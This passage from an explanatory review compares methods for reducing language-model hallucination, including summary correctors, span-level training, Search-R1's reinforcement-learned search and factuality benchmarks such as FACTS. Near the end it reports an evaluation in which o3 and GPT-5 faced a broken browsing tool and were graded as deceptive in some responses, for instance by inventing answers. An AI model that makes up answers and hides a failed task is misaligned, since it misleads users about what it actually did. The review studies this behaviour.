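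MECV's own gain was very small. On the 57 flawed summaries, factuality rose from 67 to 69, and the average probability of contradicting the reference fell from 72% to 69%. Fully repairing about two of the 57 summaries would produce the same 3-point fall. MECV left the correct summaries unchanged, but most of the errors in the flawed ones remained.

Xie and Ni also replaced Qwen-Plus with Llama 3.3 70B, and the system then made no edits. They present the scores, which differed by at most 2 points, as evidence of robustness, but the scores could also mean that MECV differs little from leaving every summary unedited.

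They also count MECV's small edits as an advantage over RARR, with an edit distance below 0.01 compared with 0.14. These figures seem to measure different things. MECV's is the distance from the input, while RARR's appears to be the distance from the reference summary. A flawed summary would differ from the reference even if nobody had edited it.

A small human evaluation was more favourable. Three raters compared 50 summaries before and after correction, and the average factual reliability score rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5. This is hard to reconcile with so few edits. An average rise of 0.36 over 50 summaries is 18 points in total, and one summary can gain at most 4 (from 1 to 5), so at least five must have improved.

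Average factuality is a poor score for comparing correctors, because a system that changes nothing can score well on a test set with many correct summaries. Counting fixed and broken summaries separately would distinguish a system that edits carefully from one that makes no edits. By that standard, CoVe seems to change too much and MECV too little. RARR with the source article may lie between them, but no one has run it on the same items with an uncorrected baseline.

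### Training on marked spans

A developer who can retrain the summariser may not need a corrector. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o's marked spans as training data, so that a model would learn to avoid the unsupported words without unlearning the rest of the sentence. Their most stable method, unlikelihood training, minimises

loss = −(1 − ε) · Σ log p(token in a faithful summary) − ε · Σ log(1 − p(marked token))

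The second term is large when the model gives a marked token a high probability. Before weighting, it is 2.30 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.11 at 0.1. The method worked best with ε near 0.5 and still helped at 0.7.

Another method, task vector negation, trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then adds the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracts a fraction of the second's.

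The table gives AlignScore for Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale of 0 to 100. The baseline is the same model after ordinary training on the faithful summaries only.

| Dataset | Baseline | Unlikelihood training | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.4 |
| XSum | 90.6 | 91.9 | 93.5 |
| SAMSum | 90.0 | 91.8 | 92.8 |

GPT-4o's consistency ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, also rose, for example from 4.59 to 4.70 on XSum with unlikelihood training. AlignScore is the more independent check because GPT-4o had also marked the training data. A third measure, BARTScore, often fell, but Huang and colleagues discount it because it depends on token probabilities, which their training is designed to change.

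The gains of 1 to 3 points are about as large as the 2.7 points CAD added for the same model on ToFuEval. The datasets differ, and the trained baseline had already learned from faithful summaries, so the total benefit of training could be larger. Training also doesn't slow the model's writing, whereas Harary and colleagues' checker made an 8-billion-parameter model take about 1.4 times as long. But training requires access to the model's weights and a large set of marked summaries, and developers would have to repeat it for each new model. The checker needs only the model's token scores, and it worked on OLMo without retraining.

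## Models trained to search for themselves

Most of the search methods compared so far follow fixed rules. The system searches once, after every sentence, or whenever a token's probability falls below a threshold. Many commercial models now decide when to use a search tool, what to search for and whether to search again. Results from 7- to 8-billion-parameter models with fixed rules may not hold for these commercial models.

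### How Search-R1 learns to search

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the company trained GPT-5 to browse effectively. Open research systems show in more detail how such training can work. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. They started from Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The resulting system answers a question as follows:

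1. The model writes down its reasoning about the question.
2. If it lacks some information, it writes a search query between two special markers. The system pauses the model and runs the search.
3. The system inserts the top three Wikipedia passages into the text, and the model continues reasoning.
4. The model repeats these steps until it writes an answer between another pair of markers or has used up its limit of four actions.

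The prompt tells the model that it may search as often as it wants, but not when a search is worthwhile. The only training signal is the final answer:

reward = 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly, and 0 otherwise

Training then compares each reward with an expected value. In GRPO, one of the two algorithms tested, the model attempts each question five times, and the expected value is the average reward across those attempts. If two attempts succeed, the average is 0.4, so the successful attempts count as +0.6 and the others as −0.4, before rescaling. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts, including the search queries, more probable. The other algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward.

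In the opera example, the model would probably earn the reward more often by searching for the composer and then for "Marta Ilves death" than by searching only with the original question. Over many such questions, it can learn to search for the missing name first.

Jin and colleagues excluded the tokens of retrieved passages from the training signal because the model did not write them. This was so that the model learned to write queries and answers rather than to reproduce Wikipedia. Without this step, the 7-billion-parameter model's average exact match fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

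Search-R1 searched more often as training went on. The reward does not penalise searches, so training does little to discourage unnecessary ones. When asked for the birthplace of the singer behind the perfume Curious, the model looked up the perfume, then Britney Spears's birthplace, and then, although it already had the answer, the town of McComb, Mississippi. A version trained without search answered Houston because it misidentified the singer as Beyoncé.

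The reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, which creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticise. It also gives the model little practice in rejecting false passages, because Wikipedia is mostly accurate. This may partly explain why Search-R1 was so easily misled in the RAG-Stress test.

*ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar system, which also learned from final outcomes without examples of correct reasoning steps.

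### Trained search against naive RAG

Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, then tested it on these and five other datasets. The table gives exact-match scores, in per cent, for the 7-billion-parameter models. All rows except the last use the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue |
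|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 13.4 | 40.8 | 14.0 | 18.3 | 25.0 | 3.1 |
| Naive RAG | 34.9 | 58.5 | 39.2 | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 |
| IRCoT | 22.4 | 47.8 | 30.1 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 7.2 |
| Trained without search | 27.0 | 53.7 | 19.9 | 23.7 | 29.2 | 7.2 |
| Search-R1 | 39.3 | 61.0 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 41.4 | 14.6 |
| Search-R1, from base model | 48.0 | 63.8 | 45.7 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 |

With the same starting model, Search-R1 beat naive RAG by 7 to 18 points on the multi-hop sets but only 0.5 to 4.4 points on the single-fact sets. This fits the earlier finding that searching once, using the question as the query, is often enough for a single fact. The version trained from the base model had larger gains on single facts, but the largest was on Natural Questions, which was also in its training data.

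Part of the gain may come from learning how to answer rather than how to search. Training without search doubled the score on Natural Questions, from 13.4% to 27.0%, perhaps because the model learned to give short answers in the expected form. Jin and colleagues did not give naive RAG the same training, so the table overstates the benefit of searching repeatedly. Search-R1 scored 7 to 20 points higher than the model trained without search, which is a fairer comparison but measures the value of having search at all.

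The results also varied with the training algorithm. The average for the base model was 43.1% with PPO and 35.0% with GRPO.

Small models without such training often search badly, because they have only a prompt to go on. IRCoT scored below naive RAG on five of the six sets in the table. *Agent-Orchestrated Adaptive RAG* (Maharjan, Kaur and Molyet, 2026) prompted Llama-3.1-8B to split MuSiQue questions into parts and search for each. The share of key documents it found fell from 83% to 60%, and the time per question rose from 22 to 75 seconds. In a second test, a version that also criticised and revised its own answers took 104 seconds instead of 17, and its overall score fell. The reported rates suggest that these tests had only 16 or 17 questions each, so they are weak evidence.

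Larger models gained more from learning to search. With instruction-following models, Search-R1's average lead over naive RAG was 5.5 points at 3 billion parameters, 8.1 at 7 billion and 15.2 at 14 billion. Part of the last increase came from a drop in naive RAG's score, which was 2.3 points lower with the 14-billion-parameter model than with the 7-billion one. If the trend continues, results from small models understate how much strong models gain from repeated searching, though even the 14-billion-parameter model is much smaller than a frontier model.

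### Error rates with and without the web

OpenAI tested GPT-5's reasoning version and the older model o3 on the same prompts with browsing on and off. The prompts came from LongFact, which calls for detailed answers about concepts or particular people and places, and FActScore, which calls for biographies. o3 listed the factual claims in each answer and then checked them on the web. The error rates are percentages of claims and come from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

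| Prompts | GPT-5, no web | GPT-5, web | o3, no web | o3, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| LongFact, people and places | 1.4 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7 | 1.0 | 24.2 | 5.7 |

Browsing helped both models on every set, and most on biographies, where it removed about three-quarters of the errors. Biographies contain many names and dates, which models are more likely to lack or fail to recall than general explanations of concepts.

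Switching from o3 to GPT-5 reduced errors even more than giving o3 web access. GPT-5 without the web had a lower error rate than o3 with it on all three sets, and GPT-5 with the web had the lowest.

The grader could miss some errors that browsing causes. If a web page gives a false date, both the answering model and the grader may find that page and accept it. The error rates with browsing may therefore be slightly too low.

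The questions also affect error rates as much as the model does. Without web access, GPT-5 answered 40% of the questions wrong on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It also got 39% of its citations wrong without internet access in an outside test of literature reviews, which Human Progress describes in an extract from *Nature*. An error rate of 1% on LongFact therefore does not mean that a model rarely needs to search.

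Ordinary ChatGPT prompts also produced more errors than LongFact. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of GPT-5's claims were wrong, compared with 12.7% of o3's. GPT-5 made almost as many correct claims per answer as o3 (7.2 against 7.7), so its lower error rate does not come mainly from making fewer claims. The grading model agreed with human raters on only 75% of claims, though OpenAI found that the grader was usually right when they disagreed.

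OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that with browsing on, GPT-5.2's reasoning version made errors in fewer than 1% of its claims in each of five areas, including law, finance and current events. This rate is not comparable with the earlier 4.5% because the prompts were different. On its general set of ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI found GPT-5.2 about as accurate as its predecessors or slightly better.

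Other announcements compare models without showing how much of the improvement came from web search. For example, Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization* gives OpenAI's figure of 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims for GPT-5.5 Instant.

Google published a less favourable comparison for Gemini in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). Its two-hop questions replace a name with a description, for example by asking for the birthplace of "Yoko Ono's spouse" instead of John Lennon's. Gemini models available at the time answered 30% correctly without search and 38% with it, which suggests that search adds little if the model does not use it well.

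### Memory, search and faithfulness scored separately

The FACTS suite, which Cheng and colleagues at Google introduced in December 2025, tests several abilities separately. Three of its four parts are relevant here:

- The memory test has 2,104 questions with answers in Wikipedia, which models must answer without tools. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open-weight models had all answered wrongly.
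- The search test has 1,884 questions, mostly multi-hop, and gives every model the same search engine. Gemini 2.5 Flash had failed all of them without search.
- The faithfulness test asks for long answers or summaries based on a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. An answer fails if it contains even one unsupported claim or does not properly address the request.

The table gives the percentage of answers that passed for seven of the 15 models. All seven date from 2025.

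| Model | Memory | Search | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
| o3 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 58.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8 | 67.3 | 43.1 |

Memory scores vary by 61 points and search scores by only 20. GPT-5 mini recalled few of the facts in the memory test but scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on search. So a small model with a good search tool can make up for much of what it does not remember.

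A model's memory and search scores come from different questions, so the gap between them does not measure the benefit of search. The closest result to a before-and-after comparison is from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 60% with search on questions it had got wrong without it. That figure overstates the gain, because the model would probably get some of those questions right on a second attempt without search.

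Accuracy also hides how often a model is wrong, because some models decline to answer more often than others. The share of wrong answers is

wrong = (1 − share declined) · (1 − accuracy when answering)

On the memory test, Gemini 3 Pro declined 1.4% of questions and was right on 77.6% of the rest, while GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% and was right on 49.6% of the rest. Gemini 3 Pro therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, and GPT-5 mini to about 16%. By this measure, GPT-5 mini made fewer false statements despite having far less knowledge. On the search test, the shares were 12% for Gemini 3 Pro and 10% for GPT-5 mini.

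Models searched between three and five times per question on average, but those that searched more did not tend to score higher. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score and averaged 3.4 searches, while Grok 4 Fast averaged 4.7.

The ability to describe a source faithfully seems largely separate from the ability to find it. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the search score rose by 20 points while the faithfulness score fell by 5. o3 did well on search but passed the faithfulness test only about a third of the time. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an early OpenAI model with a browser, already reported that the model's remaining hallucinations were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining information.

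The strict pass rule makes the faithfulness scores look worse than the error rate per claim. If an answer makes 20 claims and each has a 98% chance of being supported, it passes only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). The two automatic judges are also unreliable on single answers. On 320 answers that people had rated, their F1 scores for finding unfaithful ones were only 46% and 50%. Large gaps such as o3's are probably real, but differences of a few points may not be.

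### Questions from recent documents

When a strong model answers a HotpotQA question correctly after a search, it may have known the answer already. In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three generations of Qwen models the same sports questions from early 2024, without documents. On facts that change quickly, accuracy rose from 4% for a model with training data up to mid-2023 to 27% for one with data up to mid-2024, because the newer data contained some of the answers.

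To separate retrieval from memory, Lin and colleagues built questions from scientific papers published after the tested models' training data ended. Their method, HybridRAG-Bench, has four steps:

1. Collect papers on a topic from a chosen period.
2. Have a language model extract facts as links between entities, such as a method and the dataset it was tested on. Together, these links form a knowledge graph.
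3. Choose a path through the graph and have a model write a question about it, using the supporting text. A path with two or more links gives a multi-hop question.
4. Have a model check that the graph and text answer the question, and discard unclear questions.

This produced 2,869 questions on reinforcement learning, governance and bioinformatics. "Difficult" multi-hop questions pass through entities with many links, so a search returns many similar but irrelevant passages. The table gives Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy in per cent, first when reasoning without documents and then with naive RAG.

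| Question type | Reinforcement learning | Governance | Bioinformatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 25.2 → 53.6 | 27.5 → 51.7 | 32.2 → 51.7 |
| Multi-hop | 25.9 → 41.8 | 24.8 → 35.2 | 18.1 → 34.7 |
| Difficult multi-hop | 23.8 → 29.3 | 21.0 → 23.5 | 22.6 → 22.1 |
| Counterfactual | 87.0 → 48.5 | 91.9 → 23.4 | 83.4 → 40.7 |

Naive RAG added 20 to 28 points on single-hop questions but almost nothing on difficult multi-hop ones. The weakness of a single search is therefore not limited to small models or old Wikipedia questions.

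Counterfactual questions ask what would change if, for example, a study had used another method. Qwen could usually answer them by careful reasoning alone, and the retrieved passages made its answers much worse, perhaps because they do not discuss the imagined case, which could lead the model to decline to answer. These questions also show that a model can answer correctly without retrieval even when the documents are recent.

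Counterfactual questions also affect the overall scores. With naive RAG, DeepSeek V3.2, a model with 685 billion parameters, gained 6 points on reinforcement learning and 9 on bioinformatics, but lost 2 on governance, where counterfactual questions were most common. Llama-3.1-8B gained 12 to 19 points on the same three sets. The larger model gained less from one search, partly because it scored much higher without documents.

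Methods that follow links in the graph did better. On difficult multi-hop questions, Think-on-Graph 2.0 beat naive RAG by 15, 6 and 30 points with Qwen. The best method, EvoReasoner, raised DeepSeek's overall accuracy on reinforcement learning from 38% to 76%. These methods had an advantage because they searched the same graph that Lin and colleagues had used to make the questions. EvoReasoner also comes from the same earlier work as the tool that built the graph. The gains would probably be smaller with ordinary documents and no ready-made graph.

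### What outside users can still change

The distinction between fetching documents first and fetching evidence for doubtful statements is less clear in models trained to search. Search-R1 can search before it has any answer, or to confirm one it has already found, without a separate trigger. But a model that is confident in a false answer may still not search. Frequent searching reduces this risk but takes more time and computation.

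A model trained to search also needs to respond properly when its search fails. OpenAI gave models tasks that required browsing, then disabled the tool or made it return errors. A grader classed 61% of o3's responses and 11% of GPT-5's as deceptive, for instance because the model made up an answer. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to admit when it could not complete such tasks.

Developers have fewer choices with a closed model. TrustList's *GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026) lists the controls for a recent OpenAI model. Developers can set how much it reasons, let it search the web or their own files, connect it to other tools and require a fixed output format. They cannot fine-tune it, which rules out both the kind of training that Search-R1 received and the span-level training that improved summaries.

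They can still supply documents in the prompt, which can hold about a million tokens. A small collection would fit without any search, but a million-token prompt costs $2, or about 10 cents if OpenAI has already stored the text from an earlier request. A 5,000-token prompt with a few retrieved passages costs half a cent, so retrieval is still useful even when it isn't necessary.

Methods that work on finished text, such as RARR and CORTEX, also remain available, as does comparing several sampled answers.

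Outside developers usually cannot use decoding-time correction on a closed model, because it needs token scores or internal states. The company that runs the model could use it, but the developers could not switch it on or compare the results.

The evidence on these methods therefore comes from open models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters. At that size, DoLa did not improve results, but context-aware decoding still made Llama 3 follow altered documents more often. Whether a frontier model would respond the same way is unknown. Making it follow documents more closely could also weaken the resistance to false passages that large commercial models showed in the RAG-Stress test.
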